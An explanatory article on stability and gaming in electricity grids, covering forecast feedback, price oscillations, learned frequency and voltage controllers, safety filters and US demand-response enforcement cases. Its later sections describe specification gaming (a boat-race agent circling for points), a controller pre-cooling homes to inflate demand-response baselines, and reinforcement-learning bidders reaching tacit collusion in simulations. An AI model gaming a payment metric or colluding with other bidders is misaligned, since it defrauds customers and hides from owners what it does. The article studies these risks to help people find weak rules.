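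## Checking that forecasts, prices and learned controllers stay stable together

When a utility tests a forecast on a past storm, it assumes that the forecast did not affect the load. That is reasonable for household heating, but not where large customers read the forecast and change their consumption in response. Engineers call this a closed loop, because the system's output affects its later inputs. Prices and automatic controllers form closed loops too, and a part that works well alone can make the whole loop unstable.

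### Texas customers who prevent the peaks they predict

In Texas, a large customer's transmission charge depends on its consumption during four 15-minute intervals of the previous summer, when grid load peaked in June, July, August and September. The industry calls this 4CP, for four coincident peaks. *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response* (Collins, 2026), a paper for ERCOT's board, gives the 2025 rate as $68.55 per kilowatt. A 100 MW site that shut down for exactly those four intervals would lose one hour of production and save about $6.9 million.

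Nobody knows which intervals will count until the month is over, so customers forecast the peak and cut their use whenever a peak looks likely. In 2024 these cuts reached almost 5,000 MW. If enough customers expect the peak at 5 p.m. on Thursday, their cuts can move the peak to another day.

*ERCOT's 4CP Summer Demand Roller Coaster Takes Off as Storage Flips Outcomes*, by the data company Grid Status, describes a similar case from June 2024. Most large customers believed that the month's peak was on Thursday the 27th. Many kept cutting their use over the next few days to be safe, but nearly all of them ran normally on Sunday the 30th. The official figure leaves out the power that batteries draw to charge, which was more than 500 MW in the Thursday interval and only 63 MW at 17:45 on Sunday. After that adjustment, Sunday's load was 230 MW higher than Thursday's, and ERCOT (2024) reported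 30 June to the state as the official peak date. A few Bitcoin mines were each large enough to have reversed the result alone. At the rate Grid Status uses, $66.67 per kilowatt, the mistake cost a 100 MW site about $1.7 million.

Reactions like these make a forecast hard to score. Suppose a forecaster correctly warns of a peak and customers respond by cutting 3 GW. The load is then 3 GW below the forecast, which is recorded as a large error. A model retrained on that record will predict lower load on the next similar afternoon. Customers who trust it won't cut, and the forecast will be 3 GW too low.

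### Performative prediction

Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues set out a general theory of forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict in 2020, and called the subject performative prediction. Its main question is whether a model that is repeatedly retrained eventually stops changing.

Suppose load on a hot afternoon would reach 85 GW if nobody reacted, and customers cut s GW for every GW by which the forecast exceeds 80 GW. A forecast of f, if it is above 80 GW, then produces this load:

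load = 85 − s × (f − 80)

If s is 0.5, a forecast of 85 GW produces a load of 82.5 GW. Using that as the next forecast produces 83.75 GW, and further rounds converge on 83.3 GW, the only forecast that comes true. If s is 1.2, a forecast of 85 GW produces a load of 79 GW. A forecast of 79 GW prompts no cuts, so the load returns to 85 GW, and the forecast alternates between the two values for as long as the retraining continues. Retraining never reaches the forecast that would come true, which is about 82.3 GW.

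Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model, specifically if ε < γ/β. Here ε is how far the data shift for each unit of change in the model, γ is how sharply the training loss curves, and β is how fast the slope of the loss can change. In the example, with squared error as the loss, γ equals β and ε equals s, so the condition is s < 1. The theorem requires a bowl-shaped loss function, which deep neural networks generally lack, so for them the condition is only a guide.

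The theory also distinguishes a stable forecast from the one with the lowest error, because a model can sometimes lower its error by moving the load to a level that is easier to predict. Neither is necessarily good for the grid. A forecast that prompted factories to shut down every summer afternoon could be very accurate, but the shutdowns could be very expensive.

The practical remedy is to forecast the underlying load and customers' reaction separately. ERCOT's *2025 LTLF Report* (2025), its long-term load forecast, does this for about 3,700 MW of large flexible loads. Based on past behaviour, ERCOT assumes that in summer these loads fall to 50 per cent in the hours of the coincident peak, and to 15 per cent when net load peaks. The larger drop probably reflects high prices in the evening, when solar output fades. The transmission charge gives customers no reason to cut their load then,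 and Charles River Associates, the consultancy whose study Collins presents, criticises it for that.

A model based on customers' past reactions to transmission charges is valid only while the rules for those charges stay the same. A 2025 Texas law requires the state's utility commission to amend its rules on these charges by 31 December 2026. If the new rules spread the charge over more hours or seasons, records of past reactions will be of little use for predicting how customers behave the next summer.

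### How a price can amplify a disturbance

Prices can form a similar loop within minutes. Suppose customers reduce their demand by b MW for each dollar the price was above normal in the last period, and the price rises by c dollars for each extra MW of demand. A disturbance that adds d MW of demand raises the price by c × d dollars. In the next period, demand is b × c × d MW below normal, which lowers the price and raises demand in the period after that. Each period multiplies the disturbance by −b × c.

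| Period | bc = 0.8 | bc = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 1 | −800 MW | −1,200 MW |
| 2 | 640 MW | 1,440 MW |
| 3 | −512 MW | −1,728 MW |
| 4 | 410 MW | 2,074 MW |

With five-minute prices, the swings in the left column fall below 100 MW within an hour. Those in the right column would pass 6,000 MW in 50 minutes if nothing limited them, but they stop growing once every flexible device is fully on or fully off. The grid is then left with a lasting oscillation as large as its flexible load.

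The value of bc changes with conditions. If each extra GW raises the price by $20, c is 0.02, and customers who shed 40 MW per dollar give a bc of 0.8. When few plants are left to start, an extra GW might raise the price by $100, and the same customers then give a bc of 4. Customers' response also varies with price. According to Collins, ERCOT found that crypto mines in West Texas react less to prices up to about $50 per MWh and clearly cut back above $88. Most customers in programmes that follow the market price respond only above $200, which prices in central Texas exceeded in 0.5 per cent of intervals in 2025. An estimate of bc from a full year of data would therefore mostly reflect periods when the loop was harmless.

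Batteries can go through the same loop once a day. Suppose thousands of identical home batteries charge in whichever hour was cheapest the day before. If that was 2 a.m., their charging raises the 2 a.m. price, so they all move to 3 a.m. the next night and then move back. A random delay of a few minutes doesn't help, because the batteries still charge in the same hour. Their software needs a price forecast that accounts for their combined charging.

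### What is known about real-time pricing

*Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) analysed a more general version of the loop, with curves in place of straight lines. In the basic model, the system operator assumes that demand in the next period will equal the last period's. It finds the cheapest generation to meet that demand and announces the cost of the last MW as the price. Customers then decide how much to use. They submit no bids, so the operator learns their response only afterwards.

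The result depends on relative price elasticity, which is the percentage change in demand for a 1 per cent change in price, divided by the corresponding percentage change in supply. Where supply and demand balance, its size equals bc. Roozbehani and colleagues proved that the market is stable if the largest value of this ratio, θ, over all possible prices is below 1. They also showed that volatility, measured by the average relative change in supply from one period to the next, is at most C/(1 − θ), where C depends on the size of the disturbances. Raising θ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies this limit by five.

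A market can be stable even when the ratio is above 1. In one of the paper's examples the ratio reaches 2, but the market is stable because some of the demand doesn't respond to price. The paper proves this with a broader definition of elasticity. It concludes that real-time pricing is unlikely to cause serious trouble when a small share of customers faces it, but becomes a concern when a large share does.

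The simulations support this. In one market, where almost all demand followed a price that changed every five minutes, volatility was 51 times as high as with fixed demand. In another, where about 70 per cent of demand was fixed, it was 2.3 times as high. The two markets also had different cost curves, so the share of responsive demand doesn't explain the whole difference. Predicting demand from several past periods instead of one could calm small disturbances, but it stabilised the market after large ones only when the ratio was barely above 1.

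The model leaves out congestion, line losses and limits on generator capacity, and assumes ample reserves, so it excludes most of what makes a grid fragile under stress. Roozbehani and colleagues leave open whether network limits would make the feedback loop more or less stable. They also note that responsive demand may be worth having when supply is volatile, as with wind power.

This seems to conflict with Hirth's finding that local peaks hardly grow when prices respond to car charging. The results differ because Hirth's retailers anticipate how demand will respond, whereas here the price reacts one period late. A market can come close to Hirth's case if flexible customers submit bids, because the operator can then set price and demand together.

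### What damping and delay change

Damping means responding only partially to each signal. Suppose customers move only halfway each period from their current demand to the demand they would choose at the current price. The multiplier then changes from −bc to 1 − 0.5 × (1 + bc). If bc is 1.2, the new multiplier is −0.1, so a disturbance of 1,000 MW shrinks to 100 MW in one period and 10 MW in the next.

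Delay can make the halfway rule unstable. At a bc of 2.5, the rule still gives a multiplier of −0.75, so disturbances die out. But if the price reaches customers one period later, a disturbance of 1,000 MW becomes 500, −1,000, −1,125, 688 and then 1,750 MW over the next five periods. In a loop without damping, the extra delay makes the swings slower but leaves the stability limit at a bc of 1.

Inattentive customers and slow equipment naturally damp swings in price and demand. Software that checks every price and fully adjusts a battery within seconds removes that damping. Each owner saves money by installing such software, but if enough owners do, the market can become unstable.

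### Proving that a system settles

A system is stable here if it stays near its steady state after a disturbance and eventually returns to it. Simulation can show this only for the disturbances it includes. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov devised a more general method in 1892.

A Lyapunov function is a number calculated from the state of the system. It is zero at the steady state and positive everywhere else, and it keeps falling as the system moves. For a marble rolling in a bowl, energy is a Lyapunov function, since friction drains it until the marble rests at the bottom. In the price loop, the square of the disturbance can serve as one. Each period multiplies it by (bc)², which is 0.64 when bc is 0.8, so it shrinks towards zero from any starting point. Roozbehani and colleagues used the gap between demand and supply at the current price as their Lyapunov function.

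The method can provide a rule for the shape of a learned controller. If every controller of that shape makes the Lyapunov function fall, any controller that training picks from them will be stable, at least in the model.

### Learned frequency control

Solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, and software can give an inverter almost any response to a change in frequency. The usual response is linear droop, in which output changes in proportion to the frequency deviation. Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, trained neural networks to find a better response curve for each inverter.

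Their model describes the frequency at each point on the grid with this equation:

M × dω/dt = p − D × ω − u(ω) − flow to neighbours

Here ω is the deviation from normal frequency, M is the inertia, p is the net power supplied at that point, and D is the natural response of generators and loads. The controller u(ω) sets how much the inverter reduces its output. The flow to neighbours depends on the angles between machines.

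The Lyapunov function adds the machines' kinetic energy relative to the steady state, the potential energy stored in their angles, and a small correction term. Cui and colleagues showed that this total always falls over time if the controller's output, u, never decreases as the frequency rises. The output must also be zero at normal frequency.

They then built the rule into the network. Each controller is a chain of straight segments that never slope downwards. The chain passes through zero and flattens when the inverter reaches its maximum or minimum output. Training adjusts the segments to lower a score that combines the largest frequency deviation with a penalty for control effort. Each training run simulated two seconds.

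Cui and colleagues ran their simulations on a standard model of the New England grid with 39 connection points and 10 generators, using a more detailed generator model than the one in the proof. They also trained a network without the shape rule. Its training score levelled off as expected, but in the test it caused large, growing oscillations. Training can check only a finite number of runs, and this controller's score did not reveal the problem.

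In this test, the learned controller with the rule had an average score 11.39 per cent better than that of the best linear droop controller. It scored better because it used less control effort. The largest frequency deviation after a sudden increase in load was about the same with both.

The guarantee does not depend on the exact inertia or line data. It covers starting states in which the angles at connected points differ by less than 90 degrees, and it assumes lossless lines, constant voltages and controllers that react instantly.

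A stable grid may not return to 60 Hz. Suppose it loses 2,000 MW of generation, the inverters can supply only 500 MW more, and the natural response of generators and loads offsets 1,000 MW for each 1 Hz the frequency falls. The frequency would settle 1.5 Hz low, at 58.5 Hz. That is stable by the proof's definition, but relays would have started to disconnect customers at about 59.3 Hz.

### Learned voltage control

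Voltage varies from street to street, and inverters can correct it by supplying or absorbing reactive power. *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control* (Shi, Qu and colleagues, 2021) proposed a learned controller for this task. *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2022) extended its stability proof to inverters that act at fixed intervals, as real ones do.

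The model of the local grid is v = Xq + v_env, where v contains the squared voltages, q is the inverters' reactive power, and v_env is the effect of everything else, such as household load and solar output. The matrix X describes how strongly reactive power at one point affects the voltage at every other point. Each inverter measures only its own voltage and uses it to set how fast its reactive power changes. It adjusts the rate because a rule that sets the level directly from the current voltage cannot correct every disturbance.

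The condition again concerns the shape of the controller. The higher the voltage, the more the inverter must reduce its reactive power. Because it acts in steps, the response also must not be too steep for the time between them. With a single inverter, each step multiplies the voltage error by:

1 − k × X × ΔT

Here k is the steepness of the response and ΔT is the time between steps. The error shrinks toward zero if k × X × ΔT is between 0 and 2. If k × X is 4 per second, an inverter that acts every 0.1 seconds multiplies the error by 0.6 at each step. One that acts every 0.6 seconds multiplies it by −1.4, so the voltage swings grow, as the swings in the price loop did.

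Feng and colleagues used neural networks that always satisfy the direction rule and trained them on standard models of local distribution grids. The learned controllers lowered the control cost of recovering from a disturbance by more than 26.7 per cent and shortened the recovery by 23.6 per cent on average, compared with a linear controller. Standard reinforcement learning often failed to stabilise the voltage. Some of the disturbances were based on real-world data, but the grids were simulated. The stability proof ignores line losses and assumes that the grid branches outwards from a substation without forming loops.

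A related design sets a separate limit on how steeply each inverter can respond. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) reports an average cost 18.18 per cent lower than with linear control, and 5.26 per cent lower than with one cautious limit for every inverter. The single limit gave up only a small part of the benefit in that test, so a utility that doesn't trust its grid data might reasonably accept the loss.

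### Running a simulated power network

The controllers described so far turn one measurement into one output. A transmission network operator has to choose among thousands of possible actions, and reinforcement learning has had less success with this. RTE, the French system operator, developed the Grid2Op simulator, which researchers use to compete in the Learning to Run a Power Network series. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes test grids with 5 to 118 substations, some with an artificial opponent to make them harder.

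Competition results are hard to compare because each team chose its own inputs and its own small set of actions. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) turned the simulator into a set of standard tasks. A controller has to run a grid for a simulated month in five-minute steps. It can switch lines and rearrange connections inside substations, or change the output of power plants. The run ends early if the grid can't meet demand or splits apart. The score, called the survival rate, is the share of the month completed.

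The table shows the best average score among three common algorithms on the easiest version of the switching tasks. The rules in the last column come from operators' practice. One rule is to take no action while every line is below 95 per cent of its capacity, and the other is to restore the original connections once the danger has passed.

| Test grid | Learning alone | Learning with an operator's rule |
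|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, planned maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 36 substations, maintenance and random line losses | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 118 substations, maintenance, random line losses and batteries | 0.07 | 0.28 |

A score of 0.29 means the grid ran for about nine days on average before it failed. Even 0.99 may not be good enough, because a grid that collapsed halfway through one month in fifty and ran to the end of all the others would score 0.99. That is a blackout about every four years, which no grid company would accept in return for cheaper switching.

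Marchesini and colleagues also tried to train the software to operate safely by penalizing it for overloads, load shedding and splitting the grid. On the smallest grid, the penalties made control worse and overloads more severe. The researchers suggest that the penalties made the task too hard to learn.

These were standard algorithms trained for at most 48 hours, so specialised or newer methods may do much better. The scores are averages from training, with line losses chosen at random, so they do not measure how often the software fails on a kind of fault it never saw in training. Real operators have to show that the grid can survive the loss of any single component, and Marchesini and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks check every such loss or use an opponent tailored to the software under test.

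Work on voltage emergencies has the same gap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Voltage Stability Control* (2022) trained a controller to use demand response and batteries in place of load shedding. The controller did well on every test set in a modified version of a standard Nordic grid model. The paper leaves scenarios outside the training data and delays between a command and its effect for future work.

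### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each action a learned controller proposes before the action reaches the equipment. The filter uses a model of the grid to predict the result. If the result is within the limits, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the closest safe action. Mathematicians call this replacement a projection, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) cites a design for local grids that uses it.

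A filter that checks only the next step may let the grid run right up to a limit. A barrier function prevents this by measuring the remaining margin, h, and restricting how fast it can shrink:

h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

Suppose a line can carry 500 MW and now carries 460 MW, so the margin h is 40 MW. With γ at 0.5, at least 20 MW of margin must remain after the next step. If a controller proposes to charge batteries with 70 MW over this line, the filter allows only 20 MW, and in the following step it would allow 10 MW. Barrier functions can also be built into the learned controller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) tested this on emergency voltage control in a simulated 39-point grid.

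Sometimes no safe action exists. If other customers on the same line increase their load by 60 MW, the flow reaches 520 MW even when the batteries stop charging. Discharging them would help, but not if they are empty. A good filter therefore checks several steps ahead and keeps the grid in states where a safe action will still be available. Here, that means holding back some stored energy before the evening peak, which costs money whenever the peak turns out to be mild. If there is still no safe action, the filter needs an agreed order for relaxing the limits, as with any conflicting hard limits, and someone has to receive the alarm.

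Dai and colleagues consider correcting a model's output after the fact brittle, and prefer to build constraints and worst-case tests into the design from the start. They are mainly concerned with generative AI, including the language-model agents covered in a later section. Their criticism applies less to a filter with an explicit model of the power line it protects. But such a filter still depends on the accuracy of its model and measurements, and it can interfere with a stability proof. The proof for Cui and colleagues' frequency controllers still holds when the controllers reach a fixed output limit, because the curve of output against frequency becomes flat there. If a filter reduces their output whenever a nearby line is full, the proof no longer applies, because the response then depends on something other than frequency.

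### From a proof about a model to a real grid

The proofs for both designs are mathematically sound, and they rule out a kind of failure that training scores did not reveal. How much they guarantee about a real grid depends on how closely the model matches that grid.

Incorrect grid data matter more for voltage than for frequency. The safe steepness of a voltage controller depends on X, which the utility has to estimate. X also changes when the utility switches lines to isolate a fault or carry out repairs. If the new route makes the voltage twice as sensitive to reactive power, k × X × ΔT might rise from 1.2 to 2.4. The multiplier would then go from −0.2 to −1.4, and a controller that had corrected errors almost at once would make them grow. *Online learning for robust voltage control under uncertain grid topology* (2023) addresses this problem with a controller that learns during operation.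 A simpler protection is to keep k × X × ΔT below 1, which leaves room for the sensitivity to double but slows the response in normal conditions.

Devices can also reach their limits. An inverter at full output cannot increase it, however well its controller is designed, and many inverters may reach that point together in a severe disturbance. Other equipment may disconnect. The equations of Cui and colleagues do not model data centres that disconnect after repeated voltage dips, as those in Virginia did. Each disconnection is a new disturbance, and a series of them can keep the grid from reaching the steady state that the proof describes.

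Several controllers learning at the same time can also destabilise one another. Suppose three neighbouring inverters have each learned, while the others were idle, to correct 80 per cent of a voltage error in one step. Acting together, they correct 240 per cent of it, so the error changes sign and becomes 1.4 times as large. If each then adapts to the swings the others cause, none has a fixed environment to learn from. Feng and colleagues' design preserves stability both during and after training, provided that every inverter follows the shape rule and the limit on steepness allows for all of them. A utility can require this of its own inverters, but it is harder to enforce when different companies supply the devices and update their software separately.

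A utility should therefore test how far conditions can move from their expected values before the loop becomes unstable. In the same multi-copy simulation that tests for synchronised switching, engineers can strengthen the response until oscillations grow, then repeat the test with longer delays, with each important line out of service, and with many devices already at their limits. When testing prices, they should use supply costs from the tightest hours of the year. If doubling the delay starts an oscillation, the controller is too aggressive, even if it scored best in training.

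Once the system is running, back-and-forth swings that don't shrink are a warning sign, and software can detect them within a few cycles. The quickest remedy is usually to weaken every controller's response or return to a linear rule. The fallback needs the same tests because, as Feng and colleagues point out, even ordinary droop control can become unstable if its slope is wrong.

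## Guarding against participants who game the measurements

A stable controller can still earn money without helping the grid. Demand-response programmes pay customers for electricity they did not use. Meters cannot record that amount, so the programme has to estimate it, and a customer or aggregator that can influence the estimate can earn more without cutting any load.

### Paying for electricity that nobody used

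The usual payment for a demand-response event is:

payment = price × (baseline − metered use)

The baseline is an estimate of what the customer would have used without the programme. If the baseline is 10 MW and metered use is 6 MW, the programme pays the customer for a 4 MW reduction. If the baseline is overstated at 14 MW, it pays for 8 MW, but the grid gets no more relief. Nobody can observe the true figure, because once a factory cuts its load at 5 p.m., there is no way to measure what it would otherwise have used then.

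Many programmes also make capacity payments, a fixed sum for each megawatt a customer promises to cut in an emergency. In a year without emergencies, the customer keeps the money and the promise may go untested.

Programmes estimate baselines from earlier days or from the hours around the event. Earlier days may have had different weather. The last few hours before the event reflect the day's conditions better, but by then customers often know that an event is coming, so the method that is more accurate for honest customers can also be easier to distort.

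Baseline errors cost money even if everyone is honest. Suppose the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 MW, and the programme pays for apparent reductions but charges nothing for apparent increases. A customer who changes nothing is then paid for 0.4 MW on average. Software trained to find the customers who earn an aggregator the most would favour those with erratic loads, even if nobody intended to cheat.

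### What US enforcement cases found

A paper mill in Rumford, Maine, raised its baseline without using any more electricity. The mill needed about 95 MW and normally generated nearly all of it itself. In July 2007, while the New England grid operator was setting the baseline, the mill ran its generator 30 to 40 MW below normal and spent $120,000 on replacement power. It then returned the generator to normal output and claimed the difference as demand response. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) for Rumford Paper puts the cost to New England's customers at $3.3 million over about six months, for reductions that never happened. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013), the operator normally recalculated baselines daily, but not on days when it had accepted a customer's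 offer. The mill made low offers every working day, so its inflated baseline hardly changed.

On 24 September 2010, witnesses saw the lights come on at Baltimore's Camden Yards baseball stadium, although there was no game that day. PJM had just announced an emergency event that would start in two hours. One of PJM's baseline methods compared a customer's load during an event with its load in the surrounding hours, so the lights made the later drop look larger. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) for Enerwise, the stadium's aggregator, records testimony from stadium staff that Enerwise had told them to "turn on everything" they could before events.

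The lights earned no one extra money in 2010, because PJM learned of the extra load before it settled the payments and required a different baseline, under which the stadium still met its commitment. Enerwise had profited improperly the year before. It had registered the stadium for 4.6 MW, although the two backup generators tended to trip when they ran together. For a one-hour test in August 2009, Enerwise sent an engineer to bypass a sensor, and both generators stayed on. PJM therefore paid for 1.8 MW that the stadium could not have reliably supplied in a real emergency.

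Ketchup Caddy, a company originally set up to sell a car accessory, had no demand-response customers. One co-owner wrote a program that collected customer data from a utility's website, and the company registered those customers with MISO without their knowledge. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2024), MISO's rules then allowed "mock tests", which showed on paper how a load could fall. The company sold 211 MW in MISO's 2019 capacity auction, 303 MW in 2020 and 372 MW in 2021. The other co-owner testified that he knew the customers would not respond if MISO called on them.

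MISO's market monitor reran the auctions without this capacity. FERC's staff used the results to calculate that the false offers had lowered the auction price and cost other suppliers $17.6 million, about 17 times the $1.03 million that the two owners made. False capacity can therefore reduce the income of the suppliers the grid would need in an emergency.

The Voltus case is less stark. Voltus, another aggregator, registered some customers who had not signed contracts and registered others for larger cuts than they had agreed to. In its first MISO auction, ten customers without contracts made up about 8 per cent of its 226.9 MW. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2025) in the case reports that Voltus planned to cover the gap with customers it signed up later, and that MISO had indicated it could "work with" the company on replacements. A contractor who handled registrations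 did not think this broke the rules, but considered it contrary to their "spirit". The Voltus settlement was the only one related to demand response in 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *What 2025 Enforcement Actions Show About FERC's Priorities*.

The largest recent case involves energy efficiency, which capacity markets have paid for in a similar way. FERC (2026) found that American Efficient paid retailers and manufacturers tiny sums for sales data, then claimed credit for energy savings it had done nothing to produce. FERC says the company sold more than 20 GW of this capacity in PJM's market.

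| Case | Sums | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rumford Paper, 2013 | $10 million penalty and $2.8 million to repay, settled for $3.0 million because of bankruptcy | Settlement: admitted the facts, neither admitted nor denied a violation |
| Enerwise, 2013 | $780,000 penalty, $20,726 plus interest to repay, $500,000 to invest in metering and load control | Settlement: agreed to the facts, neither admitted nor denied a violation |
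| Ketchup Caddy, 2024 | $25 million penalty for the company; $1.5 million penalty and $506,502 to repay for one co-owner | FERC finding after neither responded; penalties pending |
| Voltus, January 2025 | $10.9 million penalty and $7.1 million to repay; $1 million penalty for its former chief executive | Settlement: agreed to the facts, neither admitted nor denied a violation |
| American Efficient, April 2026 | $722 million penalty and $410 million to repay | FERC finding, which the company contested; penalty pending |

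The settlements are good evidence of what happened, since the companies agreed to the facts, but they do not establish that the conduct was fraud. In the Ketchup Caddy case, FERC treated the facts as admitted because nobody answered the charges, though it also had the co-owner's testimony. American Efficient disputed the allegations and FERC's authority, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders American Efficient to Pay $1.1 Billion* (2026). In November 2025 a federal court held that the government must win a new jury trial before it can enforce such a penalty (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Enforcement*). American Efficient filed for bankruptcy in July 2026 (Sorg, *North Carolina Energy Company Accused of Fraud Files for Bankruptcy*, 2026).

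### Offers that satisfied the market software

Participants have also gamed wholesale markets, where software schedules power plants and power lines. In California's power crisis of 2000 and 2001, Enron's traders exploited payments for relieving congested lines. In a scheme they called Death Star, they collected the payment for scheduling power against the direction of the congestion, and scheduled the same power back to where it started over lines outside the California operator's control. According to an internal memo that FERC published in 2002, Enron was paid "without actually moving any energy or relieving any congestion".

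The operator's software accepted the schedules because it had data on only part of the loop. In October 2002, the head of Enron's West Coast trading desk pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. FERC's staff concluded the following year that a real supply shortage and badly designed rules were underlying causes of the crisis, and that manipulation had made it worse.

JPMorgan's energy-trading business controlled power plants in California that were usually too expensive to run at a profit. FERC's enforcement staff identified 12 bidding strategies that the business used in California and in MISO's market between 2010 and 2012. Its offers led the market software to schedule the plants in ways that required the grid operators to pay extra, at premium rates. Some of this money was make-whole payments, the kind of uplift that PJM paid during Winter Storm Fern. In July 2013 the company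 agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and return $125 million. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied a violation.

The market software had minimised the cost of the offers it received, as designed, but customers paid more for plants they mostly did not need. When FERC approved the settlement, it wrote that it judges fraud by all the circumstances, "not by a mechanical rule limiting manipulation to tariff violations", so obeying every rule is not a complete defence. FERC cited that passage again in the Ketchup Caddy case.

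### The comparison with specification gaming

AI researchers use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective but not its purpose. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind described it in 2020 and collected dozens of examples. In one, from OpenAI in 2016, software learned to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and scored about 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race.

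The enforcement cases look similar, because a measured quantity rose while the service it was meant to measure did not. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, FERC's enforcement staff told the commissioners in November 2025 that a common theme in many of their cases was that "value needs to be provided" in return for payment. A bidding program can be given that instruction only if someone finds a way to measure value.

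The people in these cases generally understood what they were doing, whereas the boat did not understand that it was supposed to finish a race. Rumford's managers repeatedly asked their adviser whether the plan was legitimate, and the Ketchup Caddy co-owner acknowledged his deception in testimony. This difference matters for blame and for the law, but much less for the grid, because it is short of the same megawatts either way.

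Whether a learned system could do the same depends on which actions it controls. A bidder that chooses only prices and quantities could discover offers like JPMorgan's, because they were ordinary offers with unusually profitable results. It could not invent customers as Ketchup Caddy did, since that required false registrations. A controller that switches equipment could raise load before an event, possibly for an innocent reason. Smart thermostats often cool a house early to keep it comfortable while the air conditioner is off. If the baseline is taken from the hours just before the event, early cooling also raises the payment. A controller trained on comfort and revenue would learn to do more early cooling than comfort requires, and its owner might notice only that the programme seemed successful.

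Whether a controller games the measurements also depends on its time horizon. Rumford spent $120,000 before it earned anything, and expected to recover the money within a week of joining the programme. A controller trained on each day's profit would avoid that loss, while one trained on a whole season's profit might accept it.

The comparison therefore helps find weak rules but does not show how often learned systems will exploit them. None of the penalty cases FERC lists for 2025 and 2026 describes a learned bidder. Simulations provide better evidence.

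### What learning bidders do in simulations

In 2021, Thomas Wolgast, Eric Veith and Astrid Nieße tested reinforcement learning in a simulated local market for reactive power. Their software controlled some of the loads on the grid and learned to use them to exploit the market for profit. They proposed that market designers use the method to find such flaws before a market opens. The study was a proof of concept on one simulated grid, so it shows that software can learn to find a loophole, but not how common loopholes are.

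A large seller can also raise prices without exploiting a loophole. In 2020 Alexander Kell, Matthew Forshaw and Stephen McGough used 2018 data to simulate Britain's electricity market, with one learning bidder controlling the plants of a single company or a group of companies. Once the bidder controlled more than about 11 per cent of generating capacity, average prices began to rise by about 25 per cent, and above about 35 per cent they rose much more steeply. A price cap at roughly twice the average price removed much of the effect. The simulation assumed that companies in a group already acted together, so it did not test whether separate bidders would learn to do so.

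Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors keep prices high without agreeing to. The best-known experiment, a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues, was not about electricity. Two simulated firms each used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning, to choose among 15 prices. Each program received the previous round's prices and was trained to maximize only its own firm's profit. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 100 is a monopoly's, the two firms typically ended up between 70 and 90. In the main experiment the score was 85 with two firms, 64 with three and 56 with four. When the researchers forced one of the two firms to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

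Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin applied the idea to batteries in 2023. In their simulations, several independent programs bought and sold stored electricity using only past prices and their own profits. Without communicating, the programs quickly reached results that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin argued that the cause might be poor exploration rather than clever strategy, because the programs may have stopped experimenting before finding that competing would be profitable. Later work by the two economists and a colleague found that more thorough exploration made such programs more competitive, and that some more sophisticated algorithms exploited the ones that appeared to collude.

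These results may not carry over to real markets. The firms in the main experiment by Calvano and colleagues needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle. That is eight years of five-minute market intervals, or 97 years of hourly ones, and a real market would change many times in that period. A company could train its bidder in a simulator instead, but bidders that learned separately may not cooperate when they meet. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found in 2022 that prices stayed much closer to competitive levels when the programs also learned from the prices they could have charged. In a 2001 simulation of an electricity auction, James Nicolaisen, Valentin Petrov and Leigh Tesfatsion found that market power depended mainly on the market's structure and hardly on how the traders learned.

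Several features of electricity markets make tacit collusion easier. The same sellers meet every day, demand responds little to price in the short run, and a few companies may own most of the plants behind a congested line. Stephanie Assad and colleagues also found some evidence of it in a real market, among German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. This evidence justifies monitoring learning bidders for tacit collusion, but not assuming that high prices come from it.

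### Better ways to measure a reduction

Random control groups estimate the baseline directly. For each event, the operator randomly picks some enrolled homes to leave alone, and their average use shows what the other homes would have used. The standard error of the estimated reduction per home is:

σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here σ is the standard deviation of use between homes, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. Suppose 10,000 homes enrol, σ is 1.5 kW, and the true reduction is 0.5 kW per home. If the operator leaves out 1,000 homes as a control group, the other 9,000 provide 4.5 MW, and the estimate is accurate to within about 0.9 MW at the 95 per cent confidence level. The operator loses the 0.5 MW that the control homes would have provided. It has to choose the control homes itself and make sure that the aggregator does not switch their devices. The method does not work for a paper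 mill, because there is no group of similar mills to compare it with.

A large customer can buy its baseline instead. James Bushnell, Benjamin Hobbs and Frank Wolak proposed in 2009 that customers should pay for the electricity they expect to use and then sell back what they do not need. A customer that claims 14 MW when it needs 10 would have to buy the extra 4 MW first, so overstating its needs brings no reliable profit. But customers would have to forecast their own use and bear the risk of price changes, which many would rather avoid. Charging customers the real-time price removes the need for a baseline, but can create the unstable price loops described in the previous section.

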